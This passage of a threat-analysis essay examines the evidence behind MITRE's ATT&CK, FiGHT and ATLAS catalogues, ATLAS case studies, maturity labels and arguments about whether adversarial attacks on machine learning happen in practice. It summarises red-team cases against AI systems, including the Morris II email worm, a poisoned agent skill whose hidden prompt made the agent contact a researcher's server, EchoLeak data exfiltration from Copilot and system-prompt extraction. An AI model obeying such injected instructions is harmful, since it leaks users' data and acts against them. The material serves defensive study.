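where N is the number of attacks that used the technique, d is the share that a reporting company detected, p is the share of those that it published, and m is the share of the published accounts in which an analyst recorded the technique. ATT&CK's readers see something close to R, but a defender choosing priorities would like to know N. Two techniques with the same R have the same N only if d × p × m is the same for both, and the biases that MITRE lists give good reason to think it often isn't.

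Suppose attackers use stolen passwords in 500 detected intrusions and a new way of hiding code in 20. Companies publish one in 50 of the password cases, because they are routine, and half of the others. Even if analysts record every technique correctly, each technique ends up with ten reports, although stolen passwords were 25 times as common. Readers couldn't detect this difference from the ten procedures listed for each technique. Collecting more reports wouldn't help if companies kept choosing them in the same way.

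Trends have the same weakness. If a new product makes a technique easier to detect, the number of reports rises even if attackers behave exactly as before. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says that changes over time in its own data may reflect better detection more than changes in attackers' behaviour.

A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of organizations at risk during a year. Intrusion reports don't provide one, because they cover only organizations that were attacked. Even with a perfect count of published intrusions, a hospital couldn't work out how likely it is to face a given technique next year.

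Missing reports matter when estimating how common a technique is, or when inferring from a lack of reports that attackers don't use it. None of this makes a good intrusion report less reliable about the attack it describes.

### Enterprise, Mobile and ICS compared

The amount of evidence also varies within ATT&CK, whose Enterprise, Mobile and ICS parts are based on very different numbers of attackers and tools. The table uses MITRE's figures for version 20. The ratio is the total number of group, software and campaign records in each part divided by its total number of techniques and sub-techniques.

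| | Enterprise | Mobile | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 227 | 78 | 78 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 47 | 26 |
| Groups | 178 | 20 | 14 |
| Software | 842 | 128 | 25 |
| Campaigns | 57 | 3 | 10 |
| All records | 1,077 | 151 | 49 |
| Records per technique or sub-technique | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

By this measure, Enterprise has about three times as much evidence behind each entry as ICS. This is expected because companies everywhere run office networks and many security firms monitor them, while few outsiders can see inside a power station's control system.

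The ratio is very crude, however. It doesn't show how the evidence is spread, because one record may support 15 techniques, as the Ukrainian campaign does, while another technique has no record. Some records also count in more than one part of the catalogue. A better measure would be the number of procedures per technique, together with the number of techniques that have none.

The denominator also depends on how MITRE divides up behaviour. MITRE first added sub-techniques to ICS in version 19, in April 2026. If we count only top-level techniques in version 20, the ratios are 4.7 for Enterprise, 1.9 for Mobile and 0.6 for ICS. The order stays the same, but the Enterprise ratio rises from about three times the ICS ratio to more than seven times.

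The comparison also depends on which kinds of record are counted. Software makes up 85% of the Mobile records, 78% of the Enterprise records and only 51% of the ICS records. Without software, ICS has slightly more records per entry than Mobile, at 0.23 against 0.18. If only campaigns are counted, ICS has the highest rate, with 9.6 per 100 techniques and sub-techniques, against 8.1 for Enterprise and 2.4 for Mobile.

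This suggests that Mobile relies heavily on malware analysis rather than on accounts of intrusions. ICS has fewer records, but a larger share of them concern particular operations. An attack that cuts off electricity is hard to hide and likely to be investigated thoroughly. The overall ratio is therefore not a measure of the quality of the evidence. An ICS technique supported by one well-investigated campaign may have better evidence than a Mobile technique supported by several pieces of malware.

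### Fields without threat intelligence

MITRE would not give the ATT&CK name to a catalogue that relies heavily on theory or red-team work because it lacks intelligence about attackers. ICS has real groups and campaigns, but Strom and colleagues don't say how much evidence of real use even a sparse model needs to qualify as ATT&CK.

They also exclude a model from ATT&CK if it deals with something other than intrusions into computer networks, even if it has plenty of real cases. Their example is AMITT, a catalogue of misinformation campaigns that the Credibility Coalition built with ATT&CK's method.

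A lack of threat intelligence may mean that nobody is looking for attacks or that no attackers are active, and the public record looks the same in both cases. If nobody is looking, attackers may already be using the techniques that researchers describe, and the first job is to install monitoring. If no attackers are active, a defender might reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

MITRE faced this problem with 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks. In September 2022 it published the first version of FiGHT (Five-G Hierarchy of Threats), a catalogue of attacks on 5G networks. Radle, Arnoth and colleagues (2023), in *MITRE FiGHT™*, explain that stand-alone 5G networks were still in early deployment and that there was little public information about attacks on them. MITRE therefore included techniques in FiGHT that did not meet the criteria for ATT&CK.

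FiGHT uses ATT&CK's structure of tactics and techniques and some of its content. Where an ATT&CK technique works differently in a 5G network, MITRE adds an addendum. For new techniques, analysts use incident reports where they can, but they also study technical standards and common network designs to work out what an attacker could do. They include attacks on older 3G and 4G networks if those attacks appear viable on 5G. If intruders have often used a technique in office networks, that is a reason to consider it for 5G, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it there.

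MITRE labels each technique in FiGHT, its 5G framework, by the kind of evidence behind it. Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out FiGHT to Protect 5G Networks* lists the categories as theoretical, proof of concept and observed. In an interview about the project, MITRE explains that a proof of concept is a behaviour researchers have demonstrated in a laboratory. At launch, most of the techniques were theoretical or proofs of concept, drawn from academic research and other public documents. MITRE later gave ATLAS techniques a similar set of grades.

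The labels describe the catalogue more accurately than MITRE's launch announcement, which called FiGHT "a purpose-built model of observed adversary behaviors". Observed behaviors are the smallest part of it. Someone who had read only the announcement could easily have mistaken a theoretical attack for a known one, but readers can tell the difference by checking the technique's label.

Radle and colleagues expect that, until operators deploy more 5G networks and see more attacks, people will use the catalogue mainly to find places where a network lacks defences or monitoring. They suggest that rules for detecting suspicious behaviour may work better for techniques that someone has observed or at least demonstrated. The catalogue can add less to intelligence about particular attackers because there are few observations to work from. Red teams can test whether the theoretical techniques work.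 A successful test would justify changing a technique's label from "theoretical" to "proof of concept", but only an attack on a real network could justify "observed".

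## What the ATLAS case studies consist of

Like FiGHT, ATLAS labels its evidence, but in two places. MITRE classes every case study as an incident or an exercise and gives every technique a maturity label. The technique counts below cover all 178 techniques and sub-techniques in MITRE's data file for the July 2026 release (2026.07). The case-study counts cover only the first 30 records, CS0000 to CS0029, and newer records could have a different mix.

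### Incidents and exercises

Twenty-three of those 30 case studies (77%) are exercises and seven are incidents. The table sorts them by the year MITRE gives for the event.

| Year | Exercises | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020 | 6 | 4 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 7 | 1 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 7 |

The table is a poor guide to whether attacks on AI have become more common. Nine of the ten events from 2020 are among the first 13 records, which MITRE collected while it was setting up the catalogue. The count stops at CS0029, and MITRE numbers its records roughly in the order it adds them, so no events from 2025 or 2026 appear.

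Some of the dates are doubtful too. MITRE dates the security firm Skylight's attack on Cylance, a malware detector, to 7 September 2019, but links to a blog post that Skylight published on 18 July. It dates a study of poisoned training data to June 2024, although the researchers had posted the paper by February 2023. The year given for an exercise may therefore be when the work, or a later version of it, was published rather than when the attack took place.

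In one of the seven incidents, Clearview AI, it was researchers who gained access. Excluding it leaves six of the 30 records. One of those six concerns many altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal, a website where people share suspicious files. MITRE lists the actor as unknown and gives no motive. Secondary sources that call all the case studies "real-world attacks" are therefore right about at most a fifth of these records, unless they count a researcher's test as an attack.

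These are also shares of records, not of attacks. ShadowRay counts as one record, although the attackers took over many organizations' machines, and the ID.me fraud counts as one, although it involved at least 180 false claims. By contrast, Embrace the Red used much the same trick with a displayed image to extract conversations from ChatGPT and from Bard, and MITRE has a case study for each. Counting victims instead would put real attackers far ahead, since most exercises have none.

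### How the collection has changed since 2021

According to MITRE's release note, the number of case studies grew from 13 in June 2021 to 15 by October, while the matrix still had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques. In the same release, MITRE began showing examples from the case studies on each technique's page, which made the pages look more like ATT&CK's.

The July 2026 release of the matrix has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, nearly four times the 2021 total, and the number of case studies has more than doubled. The growth in between is hard to trace because the creation dates in the file are unreliable. The record for an attack on PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, has a creation date of February 2022, ten months before the attack. Only 13 of the 30 records have creation dates before October 2021, when MITRE already counted 15.

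Those 13 are also the first 13 by number, so they are almost certainly the launch set. Nine of them (69%) are exercises, compared with 14 of the next 17 (82%). The difference is too small to show a trend, since the later group would match the launch set's share with about five incidents instead of three. The record after these 30, LLM Jacking, describes criminals who used stolen credentials to reach language models in the cloud, and newer additions like it could lower the share of exercises.

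The change in targets is much clearer. The grouping in this table is an interpretation, because MITRE's target field contains free text.

| What the attack was aimed at | Exercises | Incidents | In the first 13 | In the next 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and detectors, such as malware scanners and face recognition | 9 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Language models, chatbots and translation services | 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
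| Supply chain: software, models and data that others build on | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Platforms for running AI work | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 7 | 13 | 17 |

Most of the launch set concerned systems that sort things into categories, such as safe and malicious files. The later records are mainly about chatbots and the public sites where developers get software and models. MITRE doesn't describe the target in any of the 30 as an AI agent, although a few come close. For example, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's email to answer questions, and the attack on ChatGPT could also trigger its plugins.

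The only incident in the row on language models is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016, long before companies connected language models to their email and documents. The six later cases are all exercises, so the evidence about modern chatbots in these 30 records comes entirely from researchers. The incidents mostly involve face recognition or ordinary weaknesses in the software around AI.

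### What a case study records

The two catalogues contain different information about an attack. The table compares a whole ATLAS case study with a single ATT&CK procedure.

| | ATLAS case study | ATT&CK procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An "actor" field, which can contain a researcher, a red team, a criminal or "Unknown" | A named group, program or campaign |
| Victim | A "target" field, usually a product, an organization or a set of users | No field of its own; it appears only if the analyst mentions it |
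| Date | Date of the event, to the day, month or year | None of its own, though a campaign record covers a limited period |
| Source | References for the case as a whole and, for most incidents, a "reporter" | A citation for the sentence |
| Kind of evidence | Incident or exercise | No label, since a procedure is supposed to be observed use |

In some ways the ATLAS format is better. It has fixed fields for the target and the date, and it labels each case as an incident or an exercise, so readers know whether the attacker was real. MITRE could usefully add these labels to any catalogue that mixes incidents and exercises.

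The actor field is less useful for following attackers over time. The actor is unknown in three of the seven incidents (VirusTotal, PyTorch and ShadowRay). The records for the other four list "Two individuals", "One individual", "4chan Users" and the researchers who got into Clearview AI. None names an organized group of the kind ATT&CK tracks, so a defender can't use these records to profile an attacker. ATLAS does mention such a group in its description of the Generate Malicious Commands technique, where MITRE notes that APT28, the Russian group from the earlier password-dumping example, used a publicly hosted language model in a malware campaign.

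The target listed in a case study is not always a victim. MITRE lists "HuggingFace Users" as the target of PoisonGPT, an exercise in which researchers uploaded a doctored language model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The description says that users could have downloaded the model and spread false information, but gives no example of anyone who did. Other targets, such as "New Microsoft AI Product", are too vague to identify.

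Four of the 30 records list no references. One is the VirusTotal incident, for which MITRE names the security company McAfee as the reporter but provides no link. The other three are exercises by Microsoft's and MITRE's red teams. The teams may well have good internal records, but an outsider has only MITRE's summary, which is less than the public reference MITRE wants for ATT&CK's group entries.

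Who reported a case also matters for how far to trust it. For six of the seven incidents, MITRE names a reporter. Three came from the organization behind the affected system (Microsoft, PyTorch and ID.me) and three from outside teams at McAfee, the financial company Ant Group and Oligo. For exercises there is no separate reporter, because the people who carried out the attack are normally the ones who described it. The 23 exercises divide roughly like this:

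- Outside security companies carried out six.
- University or corporate research groups carried out six.
- Companies tested their own systems, or a close copy, in five.
- Individual researchers and one security blog account for five.
- MITRE's own red team carried out one.

The first record in the catalogue, which describes a test of a detector for malicious network traffic, is written in the first person. The "we" in "we built a model" (one similar to Palo Alto Networks' production model) can only be the company's research team, so the team seems to have supplied its own text. That isn't a reason to doubt the result, and a company has little to gain from inventing a weakness in its own product. But researchers choose which tests to publish, and successful ones make better stories, so readers can learn little from the 23 exercises about how often such attacks fail.

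### Who contributes

People outside MITRE can propose case studies, techniques and mitigations (ATLAS's term for defences). Cunningham and Dotter describe new submission workflows that make this easier for "the community", but they don't say who qualifies or what evidence a proposal needs. Work apparently doesn't have to come from a well-known source to be included, since the catalogue has a test by someone known only as threlfall_hax alongside work by Google and Microsoft.

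The workflows came from Secure AI, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 so its member companies could help expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter say the phase that ended with the April 2026 release added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project therefore added more case studies than ATLAS had when it opened. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents.

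Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organizations for contributing. Several, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products or services, but the list also includes five banks and a hospital company, HCA Healthcare. Their participation could help with the shortage of incidents, because companies that use AI may see attacks that outside researchers never hear about. It is unclear whether they have shared any, because Cunningham and Dotter don't divide the new case studies into incidents and exercises or say which organization contributed what.

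MITRE now also publishes a new ATLAS release every month, so any count of its contents means little without a release number. The project also helped to produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, meant for analysing new AI security incidents quickly. If MITRE keeps doing this, more of its records may begin with an incident that affected a victim. Early accounts of an attack are often incomplete, though. In the LLM Jacking record, for instance, MITRE warns that the attack was still changing and that the case study covers only the initial reporting.

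### The maturity labels

The second kind of label applies to techniques. "Feasible" means research has shown the technique to work. "Demonstrated" means someone has shown it in an exercise on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The table shows the label counts for the July 2026 release.

| | Total | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
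| All entries | 178 | 68 (38%) | 92 (52%) | 18 (10%) |
| Techniques | 101 | 45 (45%) | 51 (50%) | 5 (5%) |
| Sub-techniques | 77 | 23 (30%) | 41 (53%) | 13 (17%) |
| Entries linked to an ATT&CK counterpart | 37 | 18 (49%) | 17 (46%) | 2 (5%) |
| Entries with no such link | 141 | 50 (35%) | 75 (53%) | 16 (11%) |
| Entries that apply only to AI agents | 27 | 8 (30%) | 16 (59%) | 3 (11%) |

MITRE grades 110 of the 178 entries (62%) as having no recorded use in an incident. The nearest figure for ATT&CK is the 24% of techniques that don't appear in the reports Rahman and colleagues studied. The two figures measure different things, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between the catalogues.

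The labels also make ATLAS look less speculative than the case studies do. More than a third of its techniques are Realized, although fewer than a quarter of the first 30 case studies are incidents. This is possible because one incident can involve many techniques, including ordinary ones. Valid Accounts (logging in with someone else's credentials) and Consumer Hardware (getting an everyday device for use in an attack) are both Realized. Entries that MITRE links to an ATT&CK counterpart are Realized more often than the rest, at 49% against 35%, so ATLAS is best documented where it overlaps with ATT&CK.

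Craft Adversarial Data, a technique specific to AI, means altering an input so that a model misreads it. Of its five sub-techniques, only Manual Modification, in which the attacker changes the input by hand and sees what works, is Realized. The three that use calculation to find the best alteration are Demonstrated, as is planting a hidden trigger. Researchers have spent years on those four methods, but MITRE has not recorded an attacker using them. It also has not recorded an attacker working out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, or reconstructing training data from a model's answers. Both of these well-known attacks on privacy are only Feasible.

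#### Techniques and their sub-techniques

A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, which means collecting publicly available AI material, is Realized, but its three sub-techniques, which cover datasets, models and AI agent configuration files, are only Demonstrated. This may be because an account of an incident mentioned public AI material without enough detail to identify which kind, as happens with vague reports in ATT&CK.

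Of the 77 sub-techniques, 32 have a lower label than the technique above them, and none has a higher one. So a Realized label on a technique means that some version of it has happened, but it may not be the version a defender is worried about.

Prompt injection, for example, is Realized as a technique, and so is its direct form, in which the attacker types instructions to the model. The indirect form, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, is only Demonstrated. A company whose assistant reads incoming email needs to look at the label for the indirect form, because a stranger can email the assistant but can't normally type into its chat window. If the company looked only at the technique's label, it would overestimate the evidence of real attacks.

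#### Where the labels and the evidence disagree

Some labels seem too low. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, which uses a faked voice or video to deceive someone, Feasible. Yet MITRE writes in the entry's description that attackers "have conducted extensive deepfake-assisted phishing campaigns", and cites reports of fraud, including an alleged $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup. By MITRE's definition, the label should be Realized. The most likely reason is that the labels depend on ATLAS's own case studies and nobody had linked one to this entry, but the data file doesn't explain how MITRE assigns them.

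Serverless has the same problem on a smaller scale. The entry covers attackers who run code on a big cloud provider's service so that their traffic looks harmless. It is marked Feasible, but Demonstrated would fit better because Embrace the Red's attack on Bard relied on this technique. Extract LLM System Prompt is also marked Feasible, while a sub-technique that covers almost the same thing, discovering a model's system prompt (the hidden instructions from its developer), is marked Demonstrated.

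A label could also be too high. MITRE counts Clearview AI as an incident, so a technique could become Realized because researchers used it. One incident is enough, so the label doesn't show how common a technique is. A technique seen once in 2016 gets the same label as one that criminals use every day. It is best to treat the labels as a minimum standard of evidence and to read the case studies before relying on a label.

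This matters more now that the website can filter techniques by label. Cunningham and Dotter say that the filter, which the Secure AI project added, lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". It is an improvement because a defender can separate recorded attacks from demonstrations in seconds, and ATT&CK's matrix has no such filter for its own untested techniques. But someone who selects only Realized will miss indirect prompt injection, which may be reasonable, and also deepfake phishing, which has already cost companies money.

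## Red-team exercises and research demonstrations in ATLAS

Fifty of the 68 case studies (74%) in the July 2026 release of ATLAS are exercises. Some came much closer to a real attack than others. The table compares five from MITRE's data file, starting with a laboratory test and ending with an exercise that reached strangers' computers.

| Exercise | Target | What the attacker could use | Who consented | Place on the scale |
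|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II (2024) | An AI email assistant on a test system | Email to the assistant | No outsider was involved | Laboratory result |
| Azure service (2020) | An internal Microsoft service | A valid account, then the model file and training data | Microsoft, which ran the test | Authorized attack on a production system |
| Translation copying (2020) | Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran | The public websites and programming interfaces | None recorded | Disclosed flaw |
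| Cylance bypass (2019) | Two Cylance antivirus products | The software and its detailed logs | None recorded | Disclosed flaw |
| Poisoned ClawdBot skill (2026) | People who use an AI agent | A public site for sharing add-ons | None recorded | Disclosed flaw, shown on unwitting users |

ATLAS has no field for consent, so "none recorded" doesn't prove that nobody gave it.

### What the five exercises established

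Morris II, the self-copying email prompt, spreads without anyone clicking anything. The researchers showed that each step leads to the next, from the assistant's store of old mail to its outgoing replies.

The researchers could not show how far the worm would spread outside the laboratory, because that depends on how many people use a vulnerable assistant. Suppose each infected assistant sends the prompt to 20 people before someone removes the worm. If one recipient in 50 has a vulnerable assistant, it infects 0.4 others on average and the outbreak dies out. The outbreak grows if the share is one in ten, because each infected assistant then infects two others on average.

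Microsoft's AI Red Team tested an attack on a live service. According to MITRE, the team researched the target model, entered the network with a valid account, and found and copied the model file and its training data. It used the stolen copy to prepare misleading inputs offline, tried them on the production system through an exposed API, and then replayed them to disrupt the service.

The exercise is good evidence that these steps can be combined into a complete attack. A weakness in a model is of little use to an attacker who can't reach the model, and the team started with a network account and ended up causing wrong answers in production. The exercise also shows several points where defenders could stop such an attack, mostly with ordinary measures such as protecting accounts and watching for large data transfers.

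MITRE doesn't explain how the team got the account. System owners sometimes give red teams an account to start with, and if that happened here, the exercise skipped what may be the hardest step for an outsider. We also don't know how long the disruption lasted, or whether someone with the same access could have caused it more simply, such as by deleting a file. If a simpler way existed, an attacker already inside the network would have little reason to fool the model.

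Berkeley researchers copied commercial translation services without breaking into them. They read published papers to find out what kinds of data and models the services used, submitted sentences to the public sites and trained their own model on the translations. MITRE describes the copy as close in quality to the commercial products. The researchers then used the copy to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, produce vulgar text and drop sentences.

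The researchers showed that outsiders could copy a service from its answers, and that errors found in the copy carried over to the real product. There is less evidence of harm. At the end of the case study, MITRE lists damage to the company's reputation only as something such attacks can cause. It doesn't record how many queries the researchers sent or what the work cost.

Skylight's researchers had a copy of Cylance's malware detector when they attacked it. They read Cylance's public talks and patents, switched on detailed logging and worked out from the logs how the software scored files. They found that a second model could overrule the main one if it classified a file as trustworthy. They then got malware past the detector by adding features of known good files to the malware.

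Criminals could plausibly have repeated this exercise, since Cylance sold the software to the public. But the exercise doesn't show that any would have, because malware authors had other ways to evade antivirus products.

ClawdBot, now called OpenClaw, is an AI agent that people run on their own devices and talk to through chat apps. Users can download add-ons, called skills, from a registry called ClawdHub. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill containing a prompt injection, which made ClawdBot run a command that contacted his server. According to MITRE, sixteen users downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. O'Reilly used his access only to warn them, but he could have installed malware.

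Unlike the other four, this exercise provides evidence about how real users behave. It shows that people will install such a package within hours, but not how many attackers are publishing such packages. There is also no count of the people who looked at the skill and decided against it, so the sixteen can't be turned into a rate.

### Eight cases and six objections

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) considers whether cases like these should be called real-world attacks. Under its strict definition, a real-world attack must happen outside academia, target an organization that didn't want it, and be carried out with malice.

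They started with the ATLAS case studies and dropped any that had no other detailed reference, and any in which people did all the work by hand, such as the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They then added well-known examples from elsewhere that others had called practical or real-world. The final set had eight cases, five of which match records in the current ATLAS.

Both filters limit what the sample can show. The Azure test has no references in ATLAS, so it would not have qualified. Excluding manual attacks also removed Tay, one of the few cases with real attackers and an unwilling victim. The eight cases can help show whether attacks that rely on machine learning are realistic, but they are a poor guide to how often people attack AI systems by any method.

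Raff and colleagues list six objections that can apply to a supposedly real-world case:

1. The attacker could achieve the same goal in an easier way.
2. The attack would not give a real attacker what they want.
3. The defender could largely prevent it with existing measures outside machine learning.
4. Researchers did it only in an academic setting, with prepared data and without the rest of the system.
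5. Academics imitated a real attack, or even attacked a live product, but without malice, so it is unclear who would do it in earnest.
6. An outsider reported the flaw and the victim acted on the report. Attackers would have had the ability and a motive, but nobody may have confirmed any malicious use.

The table gives their objections and their verdict for each case.

| Case | In ATLAS? | Objections | Verdict |
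|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance bypass | Yes | Reported and acted on | A robust model is one of the few workable defences |
| Copying of translation services | Yes | Academic setting; no malice; goal not met | No defence needed |
| Leak of Clearview AI's data and code | Yes | Reported and acted on | Better data security and more limited answers, with a robust model as part of the solution |
| Printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | No | Academic setting; goal not met; easier way | Change the system around the model, for example by having a person crop out the patch |
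| Evasion of Proofpoint's spam filter | Yes | Goal not met; reported and acted on | No particular defence needed, because other parts of the filter still worked |
| Fraud against a Chinese tax office | Yes | Existing measures would work | Fingerprints, or registration in person with a digital key |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | No | None | No defence needed |
| Added sound that fools a voice-recognition login | No | Academic setting; existing measures would work; goal not met | Accept only devices registered in advance |

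The most common objection, which applies to four of the eight cases, is that the attack wouldn't serve the attacker's purpose. For example, someone wearing the hat to avoid recognition would be displaying a conspicuous printed patch, which might attract a human guard's attention. The attack also worked much less well on other face-recognition models.

The translation attack covered one pair of languages, while commercial products supported more than 100 languages. Copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times and collecting original text in each language. Given that much work, Raff and colleagues think a thief might as well build a translator from scratch.

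This argument is convincing if the thief wants a complete rival to Google Translate, but a thief might want only one valuable language pair, or one skill of a larger model. A newer MITRE record suggests that such copying can be worthwhile. It covers Anthropic's February 2026 report that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to copy abilities of its Claude models.

The tax office fraud is the only case that clearly meets the strict definition. The objection to it is that fingerprints might have prevented the theft, but the theft still happened. The search-engine case has no objections, but Microsoft denied copying results in the way Google described, and neither company needed machine learning for its part.

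Raff and colleagues are most favourable to robust models in the Cylance case, because a company that sells its detector to home users can't stop attackers from studying it. But they also say in the paper that malware authors can get past all modern antivirus systems with packing, an easy and widely available way to disguise a file's contents. If so, the objection that attackers have an easier way should apply to Cylance too. The table is best read as informed judgement, since another team could easily have assigned some of the objections differently.

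They find robust models most useful when a thief has already stolen the model or its data, or when the company has to give the model to users who can take it apart. The Azure exercise is an example of theft. It supports their view that robustness is usually a second line of defence, because better protection of the account or the model file might have ended the attack before anyone prepared a misleading input.

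### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues say that training a robust model, one that attackers can't easily fool, can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training a normal model. Robust models also usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they ignore weak patterns that help prediction but are easy to exploit.

Their break-even rule weighs this loss of accuracy against the attacks a robust model would withstand, and ignores the cost of training. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by using the robust model. Assume an attack costs the company as much as an ordinary error.

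The normal model makes its usual errors on ordinary inputs and fails on every attack. Its total error rate is

(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + A × p

The robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else, so its error rate is 1 − A + z. The two rates are equal when

z = A × p

A robust model is therefore better only if it loses less accuracy than A × p. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

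In a million predictions, 10,000 inputs would be attacks. The normal model would misclassify all of them and 49,500 ordinary inputs, for a total of 59,500 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy would make the same number of errors. With only one attack in 10,000 inputs, the robust model would make more errors than the normal one if its accuracy were even a hundredth of a percentage point below the normal model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

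The rule favors robust models because it assumes every attack on a normal model succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it. At a 33% success rate, the limit in the first example drops from 0.95 points to about 0.28.

#### Attacks that cost more than ordinary errors

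The assumption of equal costs has the opposite effect. If a bank lends money to the wrong person by mistake, the borrower may return it or a court may force them to, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can then differ by orders of magnitude and that a robust model may be worth building.

If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

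z = (k × A × p) / (1 − p + k × p)

With k = 10 and the original figures, a robust model could lose up to 8.7 points of accuracy and still be worth using. With k = 100 and only one attack in 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.94 points, almost the same as in the original example. For rare attacks, this limit depends mainly on k × p, so a company can't dismiss an attack just because it is rare.

#### The missing attack rate

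None of the five exercises gives a value for p. The testers decide how many attacks to send, so the share of attacks in an exercise can't be used to estimate p in normal use. Raff and colleagues don't have a measured value either. They rate p as medium, low or close to zero for different kinds of attack, and say these ratings are partly their own judgement. Their advice that most companies should not build robust models therefore relies on a plausible guess that attacks are rare.

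They also suggest that a company could get a better estimate by having people carefully check a random sample of the model's predictions. If reviewers checked 3,000 and found no attacks, the company could be about 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of its inputs during that period. This works only if the reviewers can recognize an attack, and it doesn't rule out a burst of attacks later.

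Raff and colleagues consider robustness a priority for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other lucrative targets, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive over time, because better security elsewhere will close off easier ways in.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Many laboratory attacks use gradients, which measure how slightly altering each part of the input would change a model's output. Attackers use them to find the most effective changes. To calculate gradients exactly, an attacker needs access to the inner workings of the model, or of a copy that behaves like it.

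Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, questioned whether anyone outside research uses gradients to attack machine learning systems. The paper came out of a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, which opened with a survey of people who build such systems. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) summarizes the result: academics and industry researchers looked together for a real attacker who used gradients and could not identify one.

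MITRE has since added one case from that work to ATLAS as an incident. A commercial detector for phishing websites had logged fake pages whose makers had altered the logos of well-known brands by hand. The altered logos got past the model that detects brand imitation, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.

This case supports two of the sceptics' points. The attackers used simple methods, and fooling one model did not defeat the whole system. But it is evidence that criminals try to get around AI models, which laboratory work alone might leave in doubt. It also fits the Realized label that MITRE gives to changing inputs by hand.

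Newer work has mostly kept to the sceptical view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which discusses software that looks for intruders in network traffic, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. Attackers can't normally see inside such a system, and its owners don't let outsiders send it test queries. The paper considers blind changes to the traffic more practical because they are easy to make and require no knowledge of the model.

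Attacks that rely only on a model's answers may also be less effective than published results suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* says some papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Its tests on commercial cloud services found such attacks less effective, and it attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the earlier research.

However, a lack of evidence that attackers used gradients doesn't establish that they didn't. Investigators can't always tell from an altered file whether its maker calculated the change or found it by trial and error.

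The difference may also matter less to defenders than to researchers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the ones that work best. Such an attacker may need more attempts than one with gradients, but a company can't conclude that its detector is safe just because criminals don't use gradients.

### The case for taking demonstrations seriously

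Attackers may later adopt a method that researchers have published, as they may with ATT&CK's untested techniques. By June 2025, for example, someone had put a prompt injection into a malware prototype to mislead AI analysis tools, although it didn't work on the models that the security company Check Point tested.

Simple ideas are especially likely to spread. Raff and colleagues point out that the Cylance bypass was a rediscovery of an old trick for getting past spam filters by adding harmless words to an unwanted message. Researchers had described the trick by 2005. If different people find the same idea independently, not publishing it won't provide much protection. When defenders decide which demonstrations to worry about, the ease of the attack is probably a better guide than the success rate in the paper.

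Tests on real products can also lead to fixes before attackers exploit a flaw. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. A single malicious email could make the assistant collect sensitive information and send it to the attacker, even if the recipient never opened the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and MITRE notes no evidence that it was used in real attacks.

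Because EchoLeak was repaired, there is no way to know whether attackers would have used it, though a sceptic could say that it was never more than a demonstration. As researchers find more flaws before attackers do, there will be fewer incidents to show that their work was necessary.

Some companies reject reports for reasons much like those in the list of objections. Researchers at Lumia Security showed that an attacker could take login tokens from the memory of desktop chatbot apps and use them to read the user's conversations. Anthropic took no action because the attacker would already have to be on the victim's machine, and Microsoft replied that the attack didn't cross a security boundary. Their position is reasonable if an attacker with that much access could read the conversations anyway, but less reassuring if the tokens would let the attacker keep reading them from another machine.

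Raff and colleagues make a separate argument for attack research, and it doesn't depend on there being real attackers. If a tiny change to an input can completely alter a model's answer, researchers have learned something important about what the model relies on and how far users should trust it.

#### What AI agents change

The strongest reason to revisit the 2023 analysis is that it predates most AI agents. Raff and colleagues wrote mainly about models that classify or translate, where a successful attack produces a wrong answer. An agent can read private files, send messages and run commands. One successful attack can therefore do far more harm than an ordinary error, so k in the break-even rule could be very large.

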